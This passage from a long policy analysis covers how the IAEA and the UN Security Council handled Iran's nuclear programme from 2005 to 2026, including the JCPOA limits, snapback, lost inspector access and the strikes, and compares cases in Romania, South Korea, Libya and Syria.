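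The Board delayed reporting Iran to the Security Council, and did so again in November to give Iran another chance to negotiate, according to Iran Watch's *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006). Russia used the time to propose enriching Iran's uranium at a jointly owned plant in Russia. Iran insisted on keeping at least a pilot plant at home. In January 2006 it removed the agency's seals at Natanz and two other sites and resumed work on centrifuges.

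On 30 January Russia and China agreed to support a referral if the Council took no action until after the Board's March meeting, as Kerr (2006) reported for the Arms Control Association. The Board voted on 4 February, with five more votes in favour than in September. Comparing Iran Watch's tally with leaked results from September shows that the increase came from five countries that had abstained in September: Brazil, China, Russia, Sri Lanka and Yemen. Five supporters had also left the Board, but five new members voted in favour, so the change in membership did not affect the total. Winning over Russia and China mattered most, because either could have vetoed anything the Council tried to do next.

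Iran responded to the referral within days by stopping its application of the Additional Protocol, which it had followed voluntarily since 2003, and having the agency remove its extra cameras and seals. The agency lost much of its access to undeclared sites just as the Council took up the case.

Iran's suspension held back enrichment more effectively than any of the Council's resolutions did, although critics say the Board's delay damaged the agency's credibility. Iran was testing a ten-machine cascade at Natanz in August 2003, and in February 2006 it was again feeding gas into a cascade of ten. In the next thirty months it got about 3,800 centrifuges running. The suspension did not stop Iran from building much of the Isfahan plant during the talks.

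### Six resolutions and thousands of centrifuges

The Council began in March 2006 with a statement that was not legally binding. When Iran ignored it, the Council turned to resolutions:

| Resolution | Vote (for–against–abstaining) | What the Council demanded or imposed | What Iran did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1696, July 2006 | 14–1–0 | Suspension of enrichment and reprocessing by 31 August; no sanctions yet | Started a second cascade of 164 centrifuges |
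| 1737, December 2006 | 15–0–0 | Halt to heavy-water projects too; ban on nuclear and missile supplies; asset freezes | Began filling the large underground plant at Natanz |
| 1747, March 2007 | 15–0–0 | Ban on Iranian arms exports; more asset freezes; call for restraint in loans and arms sales | Had about 3,000 centrifuges running by November |
| 1803, March 2008 | 14–0–1 | First travel bans; calls to inspect suspicious cargo and watch Iranian banks | Had about 3,800 running by late August |
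| 1835, September 2008 | 15–0–0 | Earlier demands repeated; no new sanctions | Kept expanding, and began enriching to 20% in February 2010 |
| 1929, June 2010 | 12–2–1 | Ban on major arms sales to Iran and on work on nuclear-capable missiles; more cargo inspections; a panel of experts | Moved enrichment to 20% into a plant inside a mountain |

The first resolution changed Iran's legal position more than its behaviour. Until then Iran could fairly say it had suspended enrichment voluntarily and could resume when it liked. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) argued that Resolution 1696 made Iran's legal claims "hollow", because a binding order from the Council overrode any right to enrich under the NPT. The UN Charter supports this view because it gives members' obligations under the Charter priority over their other treaties. Iran's ambassador argued that the Council itself was violating the NPT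 by punishing a member for using a right the treaty protects, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Demands Iran Suspend Uranium Enrichment by 31 August* (2006).

Russia and China kept the early sanctions narrow. China's delegate called the December 2006 sanctions "limited and reversible", and Russia stressed that they applied only to the areas that worried the IAEA. The Council also offered to suspend them for as long as Iran suspended enrichment. This kept the Council united but did not restrict Iran's oil exports, its main source of foreign income.

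That unity weakened in 2010. In May, Brazil and Turkey persuaded Iran to agree to send 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium to Turkey in return for fuel for its research reactor. The United States and its allies objected that Iran had made much more uranium since they first suggested a similar swap and planned to keep enriching to 20%. Brazil and Turkey voted against Resolution 1929. They and Lebanon argued that the new agreement could have helped diplomacy, as the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran* (2010) records.

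Iran had about 8,500 centrifuges at Natanz by then, though fewer than half were enriching uranium. By late 2013 it had about 19,000 in all, with roughly 10,000 running. The sanctions made it harder for Iran to buy specialised materials and parts, and may have prevented faster growth, but they did not achieve the suspension the Council had demanded.

### Early notice and the plant at Fordow

In February 2003 Iran accepted modified Code 3.1, the newer rule on design information, which requires a state to declare a nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build it. In March 2007, days after the Council's third resolution, Iran told the agency it was returning to the older 180-day rule. It argued that its parliament had never ratified the change.

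The agency replied that Iran could not do this alone, because its safeguards agreement allows changes to such arrangements only if both sides agree. The text supports the agency, so Iran was breaking a rule by withholding design information. But in March 2009 the agency's legal adviser said it was "difficult to conclude" that this was in itself noncompliance, which left the penalty unclear.

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the agency that it was building another enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence services had been watching the site at Fordow, near Qom. Iran had dug the plant into a mountain and designed it for about 3,000 centrifuges. These could have done perhaps 3,000 units of enrichment work a year, while a large power reactor needs around 100,000. The plant made little sense as a fuel supplier, but it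 was big enough to make material for a bomb. Iran said it wanted to be able to keep enriching if someone bombed Natanz.

Iran had declared Fordow in time under the 180-day rule, but years late under modified Code 3.1. Iran said it decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007, after it had dropped modified Code 3.1. If it had decided before March 2007, it would have been in breach even by its own argument, and satellite images showed earlier construction at the site. The agency asked for records of the decision but had not received all of them by November 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service.

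In November 2009, the Board called Iran's silence about Fordow "inconsistent with" its obligations but did not make a new finding of noncompliance. The case was already before the Security Council, so another finding would have added little.

### What made a deal possible

The strongest economic pressure came from outside the UN. From the end of 2011, the United States threatened to cut foreign banks off from its financial system if they handled payments for Iranian oil through Iran's central bank. The European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in July 2012. Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013, its currency lost more than half its value, and its economy shrank. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, a former nuclear negotiator who had promised to seek relief from sanctions.

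These sanctions probably did more than the UN's to bring Iran to serious talks. The UN resolutions still helped, because they gave other governments a legal and political reason to restrict business with Iran. Washington would have found it harder to persuade buyers such as India, Japan and South Korea to cut their purchases if the dispute had been only between the United States and Iran.

But pressure alone had not produced an agreement. Iran kept adding centrifuges through the worst of the sanctions, and talks in 2012 and early 2013 failed. The United States then signalled, in secret meetings in Oman, that it could accept some enrichment in Iran. Under the interim deal of November 2013, a final agreement would include a limited enrichment programme. In return for modest sanctions relief, Iran stopped enriching to 20% and diluted or converted its stock of that material.

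Iran's 2005 offer of 3,000 centrifuges covered only a first stage and lacked the long-term limits and monitoring that Iran accepted ten years later, so the fact that the final deal allowed more centrifuges does not show that the Europeans should have accepted the offer. Sanctions seem to have made Iran willing to make concessions, and letting it enrich uranium made an agreement acceptable to it. Inspections did not force Iran to negotiate, but without years of inspectors' measurements the negotiators could not have set precise limits or known whether Iran was keeping them.

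### The limits of 2015

Iran, the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on 14 July 2015. Its main nuclear limits were:

| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, or the equivalent in other forms | 15 years |
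| Fordow | No enrichment | 15 years |

Iran also shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and disabled the core of its unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium for weapons.

The limits reinforced each other. The permitted 300 kg of hexafluoride contains about 203 kg of uranium, of which 7.4 kg is uranium-235. That is a tenth of the 75 kg the agency counts as a significant quantity at this level of enrichment. To make a bomb, Iran would therefore have had to start mostly from natural uranium, using centrifuges that each did at most about one unit of work a year. US officials estimated that the limits lengthened breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

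Iran agreed to resume applying the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1. Inspectors could also monitor its production of uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and of key centrifuge parts for 20, so a secret plant would have needed a secret supply of both. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, it and the IAEA had 14 days to settle the matter. A commission of the deal's eight participants then had seven days to decide, with five votes needed, and Iran had three days to comply. The Western members could outvote Iran, Russia and China together. Critics pointed out that 24 days was long enough to remove equipment or clean a small laboratory, though traces of uranium are hard to eliminate. The Additional Protocol itself sets no deadline for resolving such disputes.

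### Closing the inquiry into weapons work

The deal also required a decision on allegations that the agency had been investigating for years. Documents, many of them from foreign intelligence services, described Iranian work on explosives, detonators and a missile warhead. In November 2011 the agency published a detailed account of this evidence. One allegation concerned a chamber for explosives tests at the Parchin military base. The agency asked to visit in early 2012, but Iran refused for more than three years, while satellite images showed workers demolishing structures and moving soil at the site.

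In July 2015 Iran and the agency agreed a timetable for finishing the inquiry. Iranian staff took samples at Parchin while the agency monitored them, and critics objected that this let the suspect collect the evidence. On 2 December the Director General, Yukiya Amano, concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to a bomb before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued afterwards. The activities had not gone beyond studies and the acquisition of some technical skills, and the agency had no credible sign of any after 2009.

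Amano's report contradicted Iran's claim that it had never worked on weapons, but left some questions open. Findlay notes that Iran had not cooperated enough to settle them and that, unusually, the agency did not say it would keep pursuing them. On 15 December the Board closed its consideration of the matter without declaring every issue resolved. Governments wanted the deal to take effect and a full confession from Iran was unlikely, so they put limiting Iran's future activities ahead of establishing everything it had done.

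### How snapback reversed the veto

The Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously in Resolution 2231 on 20 July 2015. Western governments were willing to lift UN sanctions but feared that Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them. The negotiators solved this by changing the question on which the Council would vote:

1. A participant in the deal complains to the Council of "significant non-performance" of its commitments.
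2. A Council member proposes a resolution to *keep the sanctions lifted*. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council has 30 days from the complaint to adopt that resolution, which needs nine votes and no veto.
4. If it fails, the sanctions and other demands in the six earlier resolutions return automatically.

A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted, and Iran's supporters could not stop it. The complaining state did not first have to prove its complaint to a court or to the IAEA.

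Russia and China gave up their veto only for this dispute, and only until 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure less than two months before it expired. Because it restored all the sanctions at once, it was better suited to deterring major breaches than small ones. Iran had stated in the deal that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments.

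### Compliance and the American exit

The agency confirmed on 16 January 2016 that Iran had taken the required first steps, and the UN lifted most of its sanctions. Iran twice went slightly over a limit on heavy water that year and sent the excess abroad. Otherwise, the agency's reports showed Iran keeping to the nuclear limits, including after President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018.

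Trump objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in the region. Both objections concerned the deal's terms and were not evidence that Iran had broken it. The United States restored its own sanctions, and many foreign companies left Iran to avoid American penalties.

Snapback was a remedy against Iran and could not force the United States to resume sanctions relief. Iran could complain to the deal's commission, but in practice its main leverage was to reduce its own compliance. It waited fourteen months before doing so, and in July 2019 the IAEA verified that Iran had begun to exceed the limits.

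## Iran from 2018 to 2026: lost access, military strikes and a second referral

After the United States left the nuclear deal, Iran enriched more uranium to higher levels and cut back what inspectors could see. The Board of Governors found Iran in noncompliance on 12 June 2025, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. By the time the Board reported Iran to the Security Council fifteen months later, inspectors no longer knew where its highly enriched uranium was, and Russia and China were refusing to recognise the UN sanctions already in place.

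### What inspectors lost from 2021

Iran cited the clause that let it respond to renewed sanctions to justify its first breaches of the deal's limits, in 2019. Britain, France and Germany rejected the argument, although the US government has said that the deal's terms did give Iran this option, according to the Congressional Research Service. Inspectors could still measure what Iran was doing, and in November 2020 Rafael Grossi reported no change in Iran's cooperation.

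On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the modified Code 3.1, which requires early notice of new nuclear facilities. It also ended the extra monitoring it had accepted in the 2015 nuclear deal. Inspectors kept their ordinary access to declared nuclear material, but they could no longer follow the production of centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

Grossi negotiated a temporary arrangement in which the agency's cameras would keep recording and Iran would store the data, then hand it over if the deal was revived. In June 2021 an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj damaged some of the equipment. Iran removed the four cameras there, and the agency could not install replacements until December. After the Board criticised Iran in June 2022 over a separate matter, Iran had the agency remove all the surveillance equipment it had installed under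 the deal.

The agency has concluded that it cannot restore its continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges. The gap began in February 2021, more than four years before the bombing, and Iran could have made extra machines at any time since then and stored them somewhere inspectors had never visited.

Iran continued to expand its enrichment. It began enriching to 60% in April 2021. In early 2023 inspectors found that it was running two cascades at Fordow in a way it had not declared, and detected particles there enriched to up to 83.7%. The agency later considered its questions about the particles resolved, and Iran accepted more frequent inspections at the plant. A wider agreement to restore some monitoring stalled within months. By the agency's last estimate, Iran had 6,649 kg of uranium enriched above 2%, more than twenty times what the deal allowed.

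### Uranium traces at three undeclared sites

While the Additional Protocol still applied, inspectors used it in 2019 and 2020 to take samples at three places Iran had never declared: Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan. They found particles of processed uranium at all three. Between June 2020 and November 2024 the Board passed five resolutions asking Iran to cooperate with the investigation.

In 2023 Iran offered a possible explanation for the particles at one site, and the agency stopped pursuing that question. For the other two sites, Iran suggested that outsiders might have planted the uranium. It also complained that the agency was relying on false documents from Israel. Even if the documents were false, the particles would still need an explanation, because inspectors collected them themselves. Sabotage would explain them, but Iran gave the agency no technically credible account to support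 that theory.

The agency's second question was about uranium from an Iranian research laboratory. In 2022 inspectors measured material from the laboratory and found that the amount did not match Iran's records. Iran corrected its accounts in February 2024 but withdrew the correction that October. The corrected figures implied that Iran had understated the laboratory's uranium in 2003 and 2004. Some of the material was metal, the form used in a bomb, and the US ambassador to the agency asked whether any was still missing.

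In November 2024 the Board asked Grossi for a full assessment of possible undeclared material, which led to the IAEA's report of 31 May 2025. On 9 June he told the Board, in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, that the agency had found that the three sites had been part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s. Some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material, and the agency could not determine whether that material was still outside safeguards. He said Iran's attempts to clean up the sites had made the investigation harder.

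Most of this concerned events more than twenty years old, and Grossi did not report that Iran was building a bomb in 2025. But if a state cannot account for old uranium, its current declaration may be incomplete. Grossi said Iran's rapid accumulation of highly enriched uranium complicated these issues, and that the agency could not ignore a stock of more than 400 kg.

### The finding of 12 June 2025

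Three days later the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in noncompliance. It cited Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. It told Iran to explain the particles at the two unresolved sites, disclose the current location of the uranium or contaminated equipment, and give inspectors the documents and access they needed.

The Board also decided that Grossi's inability to vouch for Iran's programme raised questions for the Security Council. As in 2005, when it used similar language, it put off reporting Iran to the Council. The United States, Britain, France and Germany described the delay as a "final opportunity" for Iran to cooperate so that the Board could declare the breach remedied.

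Iran responded the same day by telling the agency that it intended to set up another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Its officials announced that the plant would be in "a secure location" and that Fordow would get much more advanced centrifuges. Iran said inspectors could examine the design information at the new site, and they planned to visit on 13 June. Israel attacked that morning, and inspectors have never been to the plant.

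### Bombing, a new law and the Cairo agreement

The United States joined the attack on 21 June. In twelve days the two countries destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran adopted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

The agency told Iran that its safeguards agreement required a special report on the bombed plants and the material in them. Iran answered that the agreement had no provisions for wartime. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Grossi said it covered every nuclear site in Iran, including the bombed ones. But within days, Iran's Supreme National Security Council announced that it would have to approve any report about those sites.

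By then Britain, France and Germany had started snapback, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The United States had tried to use it in August 2020, but the Council's president replied that a country that had left the deal could not use it. The three European governments, which had stayed in the deal, notified the Council on 28 August 2025 and offered a delay if Iran resumed talks with Washington, met its safeguards obligations and addressed its stock of highly enriched uranium.

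Iran said it had made workable proposals of its own, but the Europeans did not think it had engaged seriously. On 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deadline to April 2026 failed. The sanctions returned on 27 September, three weeks before the snapback power would have expired.

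Snapback therefore worked as its designers intended, but it also helped end the Cairo agreement. On 20 November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand full information about Iran's uranium, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*. Iran cancelled the agreement the same day, blaming both the resolution and the return of sanctions. The practical loss may have been small, because inspectors had not reached any of the bombed sites in the ten weeks the agreement lasted.

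### The war of 2026 and the June resolution

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The IAEA stopped almost all its work in the country and lost continuity of knowledge of the declared material at every Iranian facility, including those not bombed in 2025. In a confidential report that June, it said it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities", according to the Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026).

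The Board passed another resolution on 10 June, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. Liechtenstein (2026) reported in *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* that American aircraft had struck Iran early that morning.

Published accounts disagree about when the Board found Iran in noncompliance. Arms Control Today, the Arms Control Association's magazine, dates the finding to June 2026, while the Congressional Research Service says that month's resolution contained no new finding. The text, which the IAEA released the same day, supports the Research Service. In it the Board "recalls" the breaches it had identified in 2025, regrets that Iran had not corrected them in the past year and cites the same report by Grossi. The date matters because the 2025 finding came before any bombing.

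A June interim agreement between the United States and Iran broke down. In the week of the Board's September meeting, American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran hit American targets in Jordan, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

### A referral, then a veto

The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. According to the UK government, the four Western governments behind the resolution said Iran had responded to the June resolution by allowing no inspections anywhere in the country. The Board asked Grossi to send the Council the new resolution, two earlier ones and his latest report, and again endorsed a diplomatic settlement.

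After the first referral, in February 2006, the Council took less than six months to order Iran to stop enriching. After the second, it could not agree to monitor sanctions it had supposedly restored a year earlier. Snapback had revived the committee that oversees the sanctions, but the committee had no chair or panel of experts, according to The National. The dispute over who should lead it also delayed appointments to the Council's other committees. By August 2026 that deadlock had lasted a record eight months (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*).

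On 17 September the United States asked the Council to extend the expert panel's mandate, which was due to expire on 26 September. Eleven members voted in favour and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the draft, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Snapback therefore failed the test set a year earlier by Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran specialist at a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Tehran. He had told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge it by whether the United States and Europe managed to recreate the panel.

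The negotiators in 2015 found a way to prevent a veto from blocking the return of sanctions, but not the appointment of the people needed to enforce them. Governments can still apply the sanctions on their own, and Britain insists that all of them must. But without a working committee or UN investigators, countries that want to ignore the sanctions face much less scrutiny.

The votes from June 2025 onwards went as follows:

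| Date | Body | Proposal | For–against–abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Board | Find Iran in noncompliance | 19–3–11 | Passed |
| 19 September 2025 | Council | Keep UN sanctions lifted | 4–9–2 | Failed, so sanctions returned |
| 26 September 2025 | Council | Delay their return to April 2026 | 4–9–2 | Failed |
| 20 November 2025 | Board | Demand details of Iran's uranium | 19–3–12 | Passed |
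| 10 June 2026 | Board | Repeat demands for information and access | 21–3–10 | Passed |
| 9 September 2026 | Board | Report Iran to the Council | 23–3–8 | Passed |
| 17 September 2026 | Council | Renew the sanctions panel | 11–2–2 | Vetoed |

The Council discussed the referral on 27 October. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that Grossi urged Iran to admit inspectors without further delay, but that many observers saw the referral as largely symbolic because of the Russian and Chinese vetoes. Russia denied that the meeting was lawful and China attacked American policy, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) from Iran's Press TV.

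### What the agency knew at the end of 2026

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the three months before the Board's November meeting. Since June 2025, they had not verified Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, although the agency aims to check such material every month.

The agency grew increasingly worried about the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. It did not know exactly where the plant was or whether any nuclear material was there, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believed that Iran had put the plant in a tunnel network that the 2025 bombing targeted.

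On 7 December, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, said that no IAEA inspectors were in the country and that Iran's Supreme Leader had not authorised talks. He also said Iran had the expertise to rebuild its damaged plants, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

### Could Iran have admitted inspectors?

Iran argues that the attacks made inspection impossible. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board in September 2026 that giving inspectors safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". The agency's decision to withdraw its staff supports his claim for the weeks around the June 2025 bombing. The war that began in February 2026 made inspection dangerous again. Iran also has an obvious reason to hide the Isfahan plant, since Israel and the United States bombed the sites that inspectors knew about.

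Grossi countered that his inspectors had kept working in Ukraine throughout a worse and more constant war, The Jerusalem Post reported. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because the inspectors could not verify all of Ukraine's declared material in 2025 either. In November 2026 the four Western governments quoted Grossi as saying there was "no current technical reason" to keep inspectors out.

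Iran's own conduct is better evidence against its argument. In September 2025 it signed an agreement that covered inspections of the bombed sites, then cancelled it over sanctions and a Board resolution. In September 2026 President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic deal. Both episodes suggest that Iran was using access to bargain, although the danger was real at times. Its safeguards agreement doesn't allow it to withhold inspections until it gets a better deal.

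Iran also accuses the agency of serving its enemies. The accusation has some merit against the Board, where the United States co-sponsored a resolution demanding Iran's cooperation on a day when US forces were bombing Iran. It is weaker against the inspectors, whose questions about undeclared uranium arose from samples they had collected.

### The dispute over snapback

Iran, Russia and China maintain that the UN sanctions never returned. In an October 2025 letter to the Council, they argued that the Europeans had lost the right to use snapback by breaking their own commitments under the deal, and had not first completed the deal's dispute procedure. In their view, Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and the Council's work on Iran ended with it. Russia has used this argument to oppose holding meetings on the subject.

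According to the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, Britain replied in July 2026 that the Europeans had fully followed Resolution 2231 and that more than 60 IAEA reports had documented Iran's escalation. The Europeans' case differs from the failed American attempt in 2020 because they never withdrew from the deal.

The complaint about the dispute procedure is harder to dismiss. The Europeans invoked the procedure in January 2020, but the Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that any government then took action under it. However, Iran had told the EU that same month that it had exhausted the procedure for its own complaints, so another round would probably have achieved little.

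Overall, the Europeans have the better reading of the resolution, and most Council members have sided with them in votes on whether to meet. But no court has ruled on the dispute, and two permanent members can act on their own reading without penalty.

### Did the finding help bring on the strikes?

Israel attacked within a day of the Board's vote, but the campaign was too large to have been organised overnight. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said when it began that he had ordered preparations in November 2024, seven months before the vote.

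The finding may still have made the attack easier to justify. It gave Israel and the United States a new official statement that the agency could not confirm Iran's programme was peaceful. It also prompted Iran to announce a better-protected plant and faster centrifuges, which supported the argument that waiting would make an attack harder. This might have influenced the timing of the attack or how other governments reacted, but it probably did not decide whether Israel would attack.

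In Iraq, by comparison, the agency found no sign of a revived weapons programme in 2003, and the United States and its allies invaded anyway. Governments that have decided to use force do not seem to need the agency's support, though they will use its findings when the findings help their case.

The attack defeated the purpose of the Board's delay. Iran had less than a day to use its "final opportunity" before the bombing began, and afterwards its leaders could tell the public that cooperating with inspectors had not protected the country.

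### Did the strikes delay the programme or only blind the inspectors?

Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had three working enrichment plants and could have turned its 60% uranium into weapons-grade material within days or weeks. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, testified in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed enriching, and Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, said the same in April. The two governments rarely agree on such a point, which makes the claim more believable, but no inspector has confirmed it.

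The enriched uranium is a bigger problem than the ruined plants. Araghchi said in March 2026 that it was "under the rubble" and that Iran had no plan to recover it. If so, Iran still has it, since bombing can bury or scatter uranium but cannot reverse its enrichment.

Iran could enrich its 60% uranium to weapons grade without rebuilding Natanz. Producing one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium from this material takes about 126 units of enrichment work, and each of Iran's oldest centrifuges does at most about one unit a year. A single cascade of 164 of them could produce that quantity in nine or ten months, using about 42 kg of the 60% stock. Newer machines would be faster, and Iran might have some in storage, because inspectors lost track of its centrifuge production in 2021.

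Nobody outside Iran can therefore say how long the delay is. If the uranium is out of reach and Iran has no hidden centrifuges, the delay could last years. If Iran has recovered even a tenth of the stock and has a working cascade in a tunnel, the delay might already be over. Before the strikes, governments knew Iran was close to having bomb material and could watch for the last step. Iran has probably been further away since then, but governments could easily miss that step.

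Iran's actions and the strikes both contributed to this uncertainty. Iran had already ended the centrifuge monitoring, and it has refused access to the bombed sites even when the agency was ready to return. But the agency had been measuring the highly enriched uranium until the week Israel attacked. Israel and the United States damaged the plants but lost their best information about the material most useful for a bomb.

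## Romania, South Korea, Libya and Syria: breaches that ended differently

Iraq, North Korea and Iran all resisted inspectors for years. In Romania, South Korea, Libya and Syria, the IAEA settled its main questions about past violations, although in Syria this took eighteen years. In all four countries, inspectors made real progress only after the government decided to cooperate.

### Romania reports its former rulers

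Romania ratified the NPT in 1970, but its communist leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, pursued nuclear weapons in secret, according to FAS's *Romania Special Weapons*. Little about the programme is public. Scientists used hot cells, shielded rooms for handling radioactive material, to extract plutonium from research reactor fuel. The programme ended after Romanians overthrew Ceaușescu in December 1989.

On 29 April 1992 Romania's new government told the IAEA about the undeclared experiments and asked for a special inspection. The Director General explained in a letter circulated by the United Nations that inspectors had confirmed that scientists separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in December 1985. This amount is one eighty-thousandth of a significant quantity.

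The Board of Governors reported Romania to the Security Council for information only, and the Council took no action. The new government had little to fear from the report because the blame fell on Nicolae Ceaușescu, the dictator executed in 1989.

According to Crail's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*, by 2011 the agency had turned to special inspections in only one other country, North Korea.

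### South Korea's laboratory experiments

South Korea explored building a bomb in the 1970s, until the United States pressed it to stop. Its Additional Protocol came into force in February 2004 and required it to give the agency a much fuller account of its nuclear research. That August it disclosed that scientists at a government institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They made only about 200 milligrams, enriched to about 10% on average, though some reached 77%.

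Inspectors also established that South Korean scientists had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in 1982. The agency had already found traces of plutonium in samples from a research site in Seoul and had asked about them. Before the protocol took effect, South Korea had also turned down requests to visit its laser laboratories. Its disclosure was only partly voluntary, because the government was running out of ways to avoid it.

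In November 2004 the Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in noncompliance or report it to the Security Council. South Korea kept cooperating, and in 2008 the agency concluded for the first time that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

### The charge of a double standard

South Korea is an American ally, and some of its uranium was much closer to weapons grade than anything Iran was known to have enriched by then. Yet the Board found Iran in noncompliance ten months later. The Board also made no noncompliance finding against Egypt, another American partner, in 2005. To critics, the Board seemed to treat America's friends more leniently.

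Peter Jenkins, writing for the Arms Control Association, defends the Board's decision. He says its members accepted the South Korean government's assurance that it had not known about the experiments, and saw no evidence that it wanted the capacity to build a bomb. The work had also stopped. Iran, by contrast, had hidden 18 years of centrifuge work and repeatedly changed its story.

The timing also weakens the charge. When the Board considered South Korea in November 2004, it had not found Iran in noncompliance either. Findlay notes that the Director General avoided the word "non-compliance" in his reports on both countries. The Board found Iran in noncompliance only after the country had restarted uranium conversion.

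These differences justify treating Iran more severely, but they do not explain why the Board made no finding against South Korea. Romania had separated about a seventh as much plutonium as South Korea, its experiments had also ended, and its new government had reported them itself. The Board still reported Romania to the Council, for information only, and it could have done the same with South Korea.

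Jenkins concedes that a formal finding against South Korea would have been helpful, because it would have set a low bar for later cases. He thinks the decision not to make one did no lasting damage, since nothing later suggested a South Korean weapons programme. That may be true of South Korea itself, but the Board gave every state it later accused an example of an American ally it had treated more gently.

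A broader complaint concerns Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons but is not bound by the NPT. The Board is applying the law correctly when it treats Israel differently, but Iran and Syria can still point out that they face more scrutiny for having signed the treaty than Israel does for staying out.

### Libya gives up its centrifuges

Libya's programme was much more ambitious than South Korea's, but it depended on foreign suppliers. In the late 1990s Libya turned to A. Q. Khan's smuggling network for a complete enrichment plant and ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges. It also received nearly two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride and drawings for a nuclear weapon. By late 2003 Libya had assembled only a few small groups of centrifuges, and inspectors found no sign that it had enriched uranium.

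In March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, Libyan officials approached British intelligence about giving up their country's banned weapons. Secret talks with Britain and the United States followed. In October the two governments arranged the interception of the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya then let American and British experts see its weapons sites, and on 19 December it publicly renounced its weapons programme.

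The IAEA had no part in the talks. ElBaradei flew to Tripoli at the end of December, and in January 2004 the governments agreed that American and British teams would remove the equipment and the agency would verify what Libya had and seal it.

An American aircraft took the uranium hexafluoride, the weapon drawings and the most sensitive centrifuge parts to the United States that month. A ship collected most of the remaining equipment in March, and Russia took back highly enriched fuel from a research reactor. Also in March, the Board found Libya in noncompliance and reported it to the Council for information only. Inspectors kept checking Libya's account of its purchases until 2008, when the agency returned the country to routine safeguards. What they learned about Khan's network also helped them investigate Iran.

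American officials argued that Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave in because he feared sharing Saddam Hussein's fate. Others pointed out that Gaddafi had been trying to escape sanctions since the 1990s. In 1999 Libya handed over two suspects in the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The invasion of Iraq may have hurried a decision that sanctions had already made attractive. Either way, Libya wanted better relations with Washington, which the IAEA could not provide.

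In 2011 NATO aircraft supported an uprising in Libya, and rebels killed Gaddafi that October. North Korea had already said that Libya's disarmament was a trick to leave the country defenceless. In 2003 Libya was still years from having a bomb, so keeping the centrifuges might not have saved Gaddafi. But other governments could reasonably conclude that the goodwill he gained by disarming did not last.

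### Syria's bombed reactor

In a Board vote in June 2011, Russia opposed referring Syria. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) attributed this partly to NATO's readiness to help bring down Gaddafi in Libya and partly to Moscow's good relations with the Syrian government.

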